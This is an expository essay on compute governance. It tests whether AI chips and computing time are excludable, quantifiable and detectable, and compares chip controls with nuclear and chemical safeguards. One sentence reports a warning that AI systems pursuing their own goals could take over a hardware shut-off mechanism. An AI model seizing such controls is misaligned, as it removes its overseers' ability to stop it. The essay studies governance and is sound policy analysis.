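# Testing the claim that computing power is excludable, quantifiable and detectable

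## Computing power and the claim that it can be governed

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers need to train and run it. Specialists shorten "computing power" to *compute*, a word that covers both the machines and the work they do. Governments were already practising compute governance when Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the theory in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and an executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Britain, the European Union and the United States were also paying for publicly owned machines.

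These policies rest on a claim about computing power. A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to make an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone with a copy can copy again, but chips are physical objects, so a government should be able to withhold, count and find them. This claim can mean several quite different things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

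### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic that AI models need, and the ones that matter for policy are the expensive kind built for data centres. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first developed for rendering images. Operators connect thousands of chips with very fast networking to form a *cluster*, which works as a single machine. They house it in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment that can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, designed by Nvidia, the dominant designer, that Amazon's cloud business had recently announced. A standard system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Most AI developers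 rent time on chips over a network rather than owning a cluster, and outside China they rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Clusters are used for both *training* and *inference*. Training produces the model, which is a very long list of numbers called parameters. The computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts these parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when somebody types a question and the chips compute an answer. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but popular products answer millions of people, and inference already took up most AI computing before 2024. Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its workload, and Google at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. However, a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute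 are therefore much better at governing the training of a large model than a small group's use of a copy.

### Work done and capacity

*FLOP* stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures how much computation was done. *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine can compute. People confuse the two as they confuse kilowatt-hours with kilowatts.

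*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in a week (604,800 seconds) it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching that threshold at peak speed would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. Chips run below peak speed on real workloads, so an actual training run needs more chips or more time.

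The American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the speed threshold, running at full capacity, would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. A limit on capacity applies to equipment whether or not anyone has trained anything on it, while a limit on work applies to a model and requires someone to record what the equipment did.

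### The claim of February 2024

Sastry and colleagues are nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and two colleagues, calls suspicion of bias from these industry ties "healthy". Sastry and colleagues argue first that compute matters. Models tend to improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern called a scaling law, and the compute used for notable systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Second, they argue that governing compute is feasible because it has four properties that data, algorithms and talent do not share to the same degree.

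*Detectability* means that the data centres needed for large-scale AI are hard to overlook, because they hold thousands of specialised chips and draw a great deal of power. This applies to large concentrations of chips but not to a single chip in a cupboard.

*Excludability* means that particular users can be kept off the hardware. This is possible because computation requires physical chips, which users must either possess or rent. Whoever has the chips can block a user by configuring the network connection or, more crudely, by unplugging the machine. The paper pairs excludability with *rivalry*, another term from economics, which means that while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Published algorithms have neither quality. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

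The paper's opening summary covers *quantifiability* in one sentence, which says that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The longer discussion notes that chips can be counted and that each chip's specifications, such as operations per second, memory capacity and the bandwidth of its links to other chips, are given in agreed units.

*Supply-chain concentration* means that a handful of firms dominate several of the steps needed to make an AI chip, and that neither they nor newcomers can expand supply quickly. In 2024, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only ASML produced. Sastry and colleagues value this concentration because it makes compute easier to detect, withhold and count, but they warn that it could change.

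They then rate compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished product:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

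Compute is the only input rated high on every property, but the contrast is milder than the discussion of copying suggests. Data and trained models are both rated medium for excludability, presumably because a company can guard what it has not published, and trained models match compute on concentration. Market shares support the ratings in the bottom row. The other ratings rest on argument and examples, so a "high" is an informed opinion with no error bar. The table also has only one column for compute, although withholding, counting or finding chips is different from doing the same for hours of rented time or total FLOP.

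### What governments could do with it

The authors derive three capacities from these properties. *Visibility* is knowing who develops and uses large AI systems, and how. For instance, cloud companies could report their biggest customers, or chipmakers and resellers could record every transfer of AI chips in an international registry. *Allocation* is changing who gets compute, through measures such as subsidised time for universities or export bans. At the extreme, a government-run reserve could buy new chips and release them faster or slower to set the pace of the whole field. *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. A regulator could have a violator's access cut off, or require chips that cannot be linked into large clusters, or chips that start a very large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures.

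Heim and colleagues link visibility mainly with detectability, and allocation with excludability and quantifiability. The proposals are at very different stages. Some governments already subsidise computing time, whereas Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through the hardware "highly speculative". They also disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. The dangers they list include intrusions on privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power for whoever controls the chips. An appendix compares compute with uranium, another physical input that states try to track.

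### Seven questions inside three adjectives

Later writers have often repeated the claim, but not always in the same sense. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes a stronger claim about detectability, that developers need tens of thousands of chips, which "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The model answer in the textbook section *Compute Governance* calls compute "physical, excludable, and quantifiable" and omits detectability. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the original four properties in its account of who controls compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) takes "quantifiable" to mean that floating-point operations are a measurable proxy for AI capability, a claim that could be false even if the operations were counted perfectly.

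The drift is possible because the adjectives cover at least seven questions, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a chip's holder keep others off it? | How chips receive instructions and power; records of break-ins and how long they lasted |
| Can a state keep a foreign actor off both chips and rented time? | The text of export rules; smuggling cases; rental contracts; estimates of how many chips got through |
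| Can anyone count the hardware? | Sales and shipment records; agreement between independent inventories |
| Can a developer count the compute spent on a model, and can an outsider? | Outside estimates set against developers' own figures; audits of logs |
| Can an outsider find large sites? | Searches of imagery and power data, scored against a list of sites known from elsewhere |
| Can an outsider tell what a site is computing? | Experiments in which the users try to disguise the work |
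| Does the amount track what policy cares about? | Data on compute, capability and harm over several years |

The 2024 paper's argument for excludability applies to whoever physically controls the chips, since that person can disconnect a user. Hackers sometimes get in, but the owner can expel them after noticing the intrusion. But a government that wants to keep a foreign company off American chips does not hold the chips itself. It depends on sellers, resellers and data-centre operators in other countries to turn the company away, and it needs a law that requires them to.

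For four years after the US export controls of October 2022, a ban on shipping a chip to a buyer did not clearly stop the same buyer from renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that a company selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules because the company ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS changed course only in November 2026, with a rule that took effect on the 19th of that month (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Enforcement records are also hard to interpret, because a smuggling prosecution proves that chips leaked but may equally show that the authorities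 are good at catching smugglers. Prosecutions can't be used to calculate the rate of leakage without an estimate of how many smuggled chips went undetected.

A similar distinction applies to quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues' claim that compute is quantifiable is about hardware. In a footnote, they distinguish this from the compute used for a particular model. Methods exist for measuring the latter, but there is no full standard. Heim and Koessler also found no standard method in 2024, though they consider the calculation simple and cheap. They would count only the main training run, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

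"Easily measured, reported, and verified" makes three separate claims. A developer can measure its own total if it knows which chips it used, for how long and how busy they were. A regulator will receive that total only if the developer has a duty to report it and complies honestly. Verification requires somebody else to calculate or check the number without relying on the developer's word. Heim and Koessler list "easily measurable" and "externally verifiable" as separate features, and suggest that outside parties, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could help with the second. But as Ansari points out, those companies' records do not cover a developer that owns its cluster, or one that splits the work among several providers. Ansari also finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an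 independent technical check. Heim and colleagues worded the claim more carefully than the paper they were summarising, saying that compute is easy to measure, which makes reporting and verification "easier".

Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. Sastry and colleagues think most data centres are easy to identify on satellite imagery. They allow that some may be underground or within other industrial facilities, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. The number of sites a search finds does not show how complete it was unless one also knows how many it missed. A site with a large power supply could be used for an AI training run, a chatbot service or a climate simulation. Its use is not much clearer from inside, because a chip receives only very low-level instructions, which do not indicate their purpose.

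Proposals to govern compute often assume that training a leading model requires a large, detectable cluster. Newer training algorithms could let a developer spread the run over many scattered pieces of hardware. The 2024 paper mentions this possibility, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) focuses on it. If distributed training works at sufficient scale, an inspector could find every large site in a country and still miss the run.

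Even a complete and honest count of compute may not track anything a policymaker wants to control. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look but too crude to decide what should then happen to them. Small amounts of compute can still matter. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with $200 and one GPU.

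The proxy also shifts over time, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 10²⁵ in about two years at the threefold rate, or in about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. If the trend let a single consumer GPU train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. Sastry and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that the richest developers get the same efficiency gains, so as long as more compute produces more capability, the most capable model will still come from one of the few very large clusters. This helps a government concerned about the leading model much more than one concerned about a fixed level of danger, which more people can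 reach every year.

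## What each policy instrument needs from a resource

Excludability and rivalry come from the economics of public spending. In 1954 Paul Samuelson set out what he claimed was "a pure theory of government expenditure on collective consumption goods". It took him two and a half pages, according to Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. A collective consumption good is one that an extra person can enjoy without leaving less for anybody else, so Samuelson's definition rested on rivalry. The other half of today's textbook definition, that nobody can keep others from enjoying the good, owes a good deal to Richard Musgrave, writing in the 1960s. James Buchanan described club goods in 1965. Members share them, and the club can easily turn outsiders away. In 1977 Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, completed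 the scheme with common-pool resources, which people use up but which are hard to fence off. The political scientist Margaret McKean fills the four boxes with examples:

| | Exclusion easy | Exclusion difficult or costly |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Private goods: sheep, fish, chocolate cake | Common-pool goods: pasture, fishery |
| Not rivalrous | Club goods: a Kiwanis club | Public goods: defence, TV broadcasts, lighthouse beams |

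Fish and fisheries are different kinds of goods, because a fish in somebody's boat is easy to guard and a stretch of open sea is not. The same distinction applies to AI chips. A chip in a locked data centre is a private good. But for a government that wants to keep one foreign company away from every advanced chip in the world, the stock of chips is more like a fishery, because it has many owners and resellers, any of whom might let the company in. The comparison is imperfect, since every chip has an owner who could refuse.

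McKean heads the right-hand column "difficult or costly" rather than "impossible" because exclusion is nearly always possible with enough money or effort. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) go further in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, arguing that no good is excludable by nature and that a good's place in the table shifts with technology, geography and institutions. For example, a television broadcaster that scrambles its signal and sells decoders moves its programmes from the public box to the club box.

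"Compute is excludable" means that a particular actor can, to some degree, keep a particular user from using it, and that doing so is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants 10,000 chips priced at $30,000 each, and that an export ban forces it to pay smugglers 50% more. The developer still gets the chips, but its bill rises from $300 million to $450 million and it probably faces some delay. A start-up might give up at that price while a state-backed laboratory carries on, so the same ban can exclude one buyer and only raise the price for another.

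### Possession, power and the network

A chip's holder can easily exclude others from using it because instructions reach the chip only over connections that the holder controls. Cloud companies normally block users in software and unplug the machine only as a last resort. Sastry and colleagues point out that hackers who steal computing time leave traces in the machine's energy use and workload. An attentive owner therefore has a good chance of noticing them.

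This control lasts only as long as possession. After a chip is sold, neither the manufacturer nor the government of the exporting country can unplug it. Export bans therefore act before the sale, and remote shut-off is an attempt to keep some control afterward.

Rivalry also helps the holder. Computing time that goes to one user cannot be sold to another, so the operator has a commercial reason to track who is using what.

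Data and algorithms are excludable only until somebody publishes them. Sastry and colleagues expected the leading developers to grow more secretive about their algorithms, as OpenAI had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. After publication, deleting the original does not remove the copies, and a government can rely only on intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, which are harder to enforce abroad. Sastry and colleagues worry that such rules could be counterproductive, holding back domestic and law-abiding researchers while foreign or criminal ones ignore them.

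### Eight instruments

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want a way to pause the largest training runs worldwide. They divide any such regime into rules, enforcement and verification. They argue that people ignore rules nobody enforces, that enforcement without verification invites secret cheating, and that verification without clear rules has no benchmark. This division helps show which property each instrument needs. A rule about compute usually has to state an amount, so it needs quantifiability. Verification needs detectability. Enforcement needs excludability if the sanction is the loss of compute, but the sanction can also be a fine.

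A *reporting duty* obliges companies to tell a regulator about their clusters or training runs. The 2023 US executive order, for instance, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. A reporting duty needs quantifiability, because a company that cannot total its own compute does not know whether the duty applies to it. It can start without detectability, but then only honest companies report, so the regulator mostly learns about the companies that worried it least. It does not need excludability, because a regulator can fine a company for failing to report without restricting its access to chips.

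A *licence* makes a large training run unlawful without prior permission. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines licensing growing out of reporting. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. They would take part to get the newest chips, because a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them to train a leading model. Without excludability, a company that was refused a licence could train the model anyway and treat any fine as a business expense. The scheme also assumes that leading models will keep needing far more compute than small groups can afford. Belfield estimates that a run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five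 gigawatts of power, and says the proposals would be much less compelling if that trend broke.

A *cap* on training forbids any run above a set number of operations. Precise counting matters more for a cap than for a reporting duty, because a lawful run and an unlawful one may differ by a few per cent, and the developer has a strong incentive to dispute which operations count. Sastry and colleagues describe a cruder cap that doesn't require counting operations. Chips within an approved group would exchange data at full speed, but their links to anything outside the group would be very slow, which would stop anyone from building a cluster large enough for a very large run. Researchers have not yet established how slow those links would have to be.

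Governments could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. A production quota relies on a concentrated supply chain, since limiting one factory achieves nothing if ten others can expand. It would raise prices for everybody and give the government little say over who gets the chips. A government-run reserve is meant to avoid some of these problems by buying chips at market value and controlling their release. In one example from Sastry and colleagues, the reserve's administrators conclude that AI is moving somewhat too fast, so they release half of the chips ordered over the previous six months and hold the rest for at least another six.

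An *export ban* mainly needs excludability, meaning that a state can deny others access to chips it does not hold. Quantifiability matters less, but the rule still has to define which chips are too powerful to sell. According to Ansari, the American controls rest on the assumption that somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and without them a ban restricts little beyond the first sale.

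A *chip registry* records every transfer of an AI chip on its way from factory to data centre. It must identify individual chips as well as count them, because a holder who has sold one chip could otherwise show an inspector an identical one in its place. Sastry and colleagues mention physically unclonable functions, which act as a fingerprint for a device, but they regard cheap and reliable marking as unsolved. Chip production is so concentrated that hardly anyone could build a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips", and inspectors could check a known factory by comparing its declared output with its purchases of materials. Once chips leave the factory, the registry depends on audits, because an unaudited entry shows only where a chip was supposed to go.

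*Customer checks* require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing time. The industry calls them know-your-customer rules, after the banking practice. Ansari's list of things to verify includes the customer's true owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Computing power is most excludable here, because the provider holds the chips and can close an account. Providers also already count chip-hours for billing, and could set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold without looking at anybody's data or code.

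Customer checks are weakest when one customer's use has to be added up across several providers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting chips for a run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would cost roughly $100 million, assuming H100 chips working at 30% of peak speed and costing $5.60 an hour. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $520 million. If ten providers shared that run, each would have a $52 million customer, which is hard to overlook. If the developer used a thousand accounts under different names, each would spend about $520,000 and could pass for an ordinary start-up. Splitting a run so finely would be technically very awkward. Still, customer checks need a shared record of customers, or a reliable way to see through false names, before one provider's refusal can exclude a developer.

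*Subsidised access* gives computing time to people who could not otherwise afford it, and it exists because compute is rivalrous. A government can make an algorithm available to every researcher by publishing it once, but an hour on a supercomputer goes to one project at the expense of another, so somebody has to ration the hours. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource allocates time on government-owned supercomputers. Its rationale in 2023 and 2024 was that academic and non-profit projects were often outbid by rich companies for scarce machines. Such a programme must be able to quantify the time to share it out, and exclude others to keep it for the intended recipients. Detectability hardly matters, because applicants come forward themselves. Sastry and colleagues add that computing time is of little use to a team without skilled staff, that many economists would rather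 give people cash, and that a subsidised project can be as reckless as a commercial one and needs the same oversight.

*Remote shut-off* would let a regulator stop a chip in someone else's possession. In one version, a small processor on the chip holds a digitally signed certificate that the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. The regulator does not need to find the chip, because the holder has to come back for the renewal. This works only if the hardware resists tampering, since an owner who can bypass the extra processor escapes the control. Nobody has yet shown that such hardware would withstand a determined owner. Ansari reports that controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

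| Instrument | What it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Quantifiability | Companies cannot tell whether they must report |
| | Detectability | Evaders stay silent |
| Licence | Excludability | A refused applicant trains the model anyway |
| | Quantifiability and detectability | Nobody knows which runs need permission, or which lack it |
| Cap on training | Quantifiability | The limit has no definite meaning |
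| | Detectability | Hidden or divided runs exceed it |
| Export ban | Excludability by the state | Buyers go through resellers or rent instead |
| | Detectability of resale | Sellers have little reason to refuse |
| Chip registry | Quantifiability, with an identity for each chip | One chip can stand in for another |
| | Detectability during audits | Records drift away from the facts |
| Customer checks | Excludability by the provider | Identifying a forbidden customer changes nothing |
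| | Quantifiability of rented time | Large customers look like small ones |
| Subsidised access | Rivalry | There is no shortage to relieve |
| | Excludability and quantifiability | Time leaks to people outside the programme |
| Remote shut-off | Excludability after sale, through tamper-resistant hardware | Owners disable the control |

Five of the eight instruments need excludability, but different parties have to do the excluding. A cloud provider or a public supercomputing centre has the machines in its own building, so it can exclude users directly. A regulator that issues licences or bans exports usually has to act through somebody else.

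### Giving sellers a reason to refuse

Sellers will turn away a forbidden customer if refusing pays better than selling. The standard condition in the economics of law enforcement is that the probability of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *F*, must exceed the gain from the breach, *G*:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a reseller can make an extra $10,000 on each chip it diverts to a banned buyer, so that diverting 1,000 chips earns it $10 million (*G*). If the fine (*F*) is $50 million, diversion loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. If the authorities also confiscate the profit, the break-even point falls to *G*/(*F* + *G*), or about 17%. But at a detection rate of 5%, the expected fine is only $2.5 million, so smuggling is still profitable on average. The government could try to make up for poor detection by raising the fine above $200 million, but a small trading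 company couldn't pay that and would go bankrupt, so past a certain point only better detection will help.

Detectability can support excludability through audits. Belfield proposes random audits of registered chips, in which an inspector could pick entries from the registry and ask the reseller to produce those chips. If a tenth of the stock is missing, asking for one chip has a 10% chance of exposing the fraud. Asking for three raises the chance to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is enough to deter the reseller in this example. Asking for twenty raises it to 88%. Real inspectors would also face forged serial numbers and resellers who disappear before the audit. Even so, a modest registry could do a lot to support an export ban, although it wouldn't block shipments itself.

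Excludability can also make penalties heavier. A leading AI developer could pay a $50 million fine without much trouble, but it might lose its place among the leaders if it couldn't get new chips for a year. This is why Belfield's licensing scheme uses denial of access to chips as the sanction.

The condition only works on people a court can reach. *F* is the penalty offenders expect to suffer, and for a foreign state or a criminal group abroad it may be close to zero. Better detection will not deter them directly and can only put pressure on their suppliers.

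### Models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (also called weights), denying someone access to large clusters does not keep them from the model, because the training is already done. Sastry and colleagues describe the release of weights as a significant threat to any attempt to stop the spread of AI capabilities by controlling compute, since a person with moderate expertise can skip training. Anyone who receives stolen weights can skip it too.

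A service with thousands of simultaneous users still needs thousands of chips, so a government with effective chip controls could stop a company from building a popular product on a published model. The controls would not stop a small group from running one copy, and engineers keep finding ways to run models on weaker hardware. By 2023, the image generator Stable Diffusion could run on a phone, though slowly.

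If a developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets customers send queries, it can exclude people from the model by closing their accounts, as a cloud provider does with chips. A model's excludability therefore depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights, much as Rayamajhee and Paniagua would expect, and, if it doesn't, on how well it secures them. Most of the eight instruments give a government no influence over the decision to publish. A licence with conditions on release could, and Belfield adds a separate stage for this, at which regulators decide whether a finished model may be released.

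### Privacy, commercial secrets and power

The capacity to see and withhold compute is open to abuse, and Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails against several dangers.

On *privacy*, they accept that computation is now involved in people's health, finances, politics and private lives, so records of it could reveal a great deal. Requiring cloud companies to report might expose individual customers as well as firms. Their main safeguard is to exempt consumer hardware, chips not meant for AI, and small users. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and that no private individual rents $100 million of computing time.

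Exempting the machines that ordinary people own largely answered the objection in 2024, but it is less convincing as a permanent promise. As training becomes cheaper, the exempt hardware gets closer to supporting dangerous capabilities. A government then has to tolerate the danger or extend the rules to that hardware. Sastry and colleagues would leave it unregulated and use the large, regulated clusters to develop defences, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A government that has just suffered an attack may extend the rules anyway.

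*Commercial secrecy* is a problem because developers treat the compute behind a leading model as confidential. Rivals could use the figure to work out how much they would have to spend to catch up. Developers keep some of the details a regulator might want secret even from most of their own staff. A regulator that gathered these details from every company would be a prime target for espionage, and its employees might later go to work for a competitor. For now, the proposed safeguards are ordinary information security: asking for as little as possible, sending it over secure channels and restricting access. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the regulator still holds the secrets.

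The more ambitious proposal is to develop techniques that would show the regulator only whether a company had complied, perhaps as a single yes or no. This would answer most of the objection if it worked, but nobody had established that it did in 2024. Governments also want compute figures partly to forecast where AI is heading, and a yes or no would be of little use for that.

The guardrails do least about *concentration of power*. Anyone who can switch off chips, veto training runs or ration a national reserve has power over a resource that much of the economy depends on. Sastry and colleagues fear that companies would capture the regulator, and they say that centralised power has historically led to suppression of dissent and bad economic decisions. They also warn that hackers, or AI systems pursuing their own goals, could take over a shut-off mechanism. Requiring several parties to approve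 each large training run would prevent any one of them from acting recklessly alone, but it would also let any one of them block a useful technology.

The proposed remedy is to reserve the heavier controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, to review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and to set limits in statute on what a regulator may do, what it may ask and whom it may ask. Courts, internal inspectors, whistle-blower protections and public reports would keep the regulator in check. These safeguards should help somewhat where the government obeys its courts, but they offer little protection where it does not, which is where the objection matters most. A control built into hardware may also remain in place after the government that promised to use it sparingly has lost power.

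Supporters can reply that power over compute is already concentrated. A few companies design and make the chips, and a few others rent them out. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that cloud providers were using this position for political ends, though they thought it could happen. A public regulator might restrain these companies. But this reply supports some instruments better than others. A reporting duty gives the state little besides information, and a later government can drop it, as the US government did in January 2025. A shut-off in every advanced chip would let the state act immediately against anyone who uses one, so only a much graver danger than the one that justifies a reporting duty could justify it.

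## The comparison with nuclear material and scheduled chemicals

Two international bodies already count and inspect materials that could become weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Sastry and colleagues call the comparison between uranium and compute imperfect but encouraging. Nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because of particular properties of uranium and plutonium, only some of which have a counterpart in computing.

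### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA's checks, known as *safeguards*, start from the amount of material needed for one bomb. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

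The agency also has to decide how quickly to look. It estimates how long a country would need to convert each material into metal bomb parts, assuming that the workshops already exist and that the country has tested them with dummy materials. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set *timeliness goals* to go with these estimates:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
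|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg or 25 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may take longer in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material. Even the strictest goal, one month, is too slow for material already in metal form, because somebody could finish the weapon parts before inspectors arrived. But the amount and deadline at least give the agency a definite task, which is to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing.

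### Closing the books at a plutonium plant

Inspectors treat a nuclear plant much as an auditor treats a warehouse. The operator takes stock, usually once a year, and in between records everything that enters and leaves. *Material unaccounted for*, or MUF, is what the books say should be there minus what the next stocktaking finds:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Where inspectors can count separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or missing material. A plant that handles powders and solutions almost never gets zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a standard error in the material balance of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium, and 25% at a separate store of nuclear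 waste.

The Rokkasho plant in Japan extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to accounts for 2007 from CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, the later stages of the plant began the year with 737 kilograms of plutonium, gained 1,880 and shipped none. They should have held 2,617 kilograms at the end of the year, but the stocktaking found 2,612. Some of the missing 5 kilograms had gone into recorded waste, but even if none of the gap could be explained that way, measurement error alone could easily have produced it. An error of 1% on the 1,880 kilograms gives a standard deviation of about 19 kilograms, and the IAEA traditionally treats a discrepancy as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, here 38 or 56 kilograms.

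If someone had also stolen 30 kilograms, nearly four significant quantities, the gap would have been about 35 kilograms and would still have passed. A theft of 60 kilograms would have raised the gap to about 65 kilograms, above both limits.

A loss must be larger than the alarm level to be detected reliably, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. A loss exactly at the alarm level sets off the alarm only half the time. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Rokkasho at full capacity. Miller allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, and required a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, which adds another 1.645. With a standard deviation of 1%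 of the year's throughput, the smallest loss that material accounting could reliably detect was 3.29% of throughput, or 246 kilograms (more than 30 significant quantities).

More frequent stocktaking would help, since the formula includes only the material that passes through between two stocktakings. To get down to 8 kilograms this way, the plant would have to take stock about every twelve days, and errors in measuring the stock itself would then start to make up most of the total error.

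Discrepancies of this size have occurred. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms of plutonium short. The plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977. An official quoted in Dawn blamed mostly measurement problems and miscalculation. A few months later the government attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could measure plutonium in waste precisely enough to support such figures.

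Lyman is more troubled by how slowly the authorities respond. At a fuel factory on the same site, plutonium powder collected inside the equipment until about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused. After the dispute became public in 1994, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, which reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms by late 1996. Lyman advocates stricter controls and picks the bad cases, but this one shows that the system can lose track of several bombs' worth of plutonium for years even without a theft.

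Besides checking the books, the agency uses cameras and seals, which can reveal that somebody moved a container even when the missing amount is too small to measure. None of this helps find material or plants that a country has never declared. From 1993 the agency sought wider powers to look for them, and IAEA (2022) describes a growing emphasis since 2001 on assessing the "State as a whole". Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the new powers would not uncover every secret activity.

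### Chemicals by the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers many substances that industry uses in bulk, so it can't treat every tonne as suspicious. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no legitimate use. Member states may transfer them only to one another, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and control*.

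For the other schedules, duties depend on the yearly amount at a site. India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, lists these thresholds:

| Chemicals | Site must declare above | Site is open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A*, the strictest entry | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
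| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

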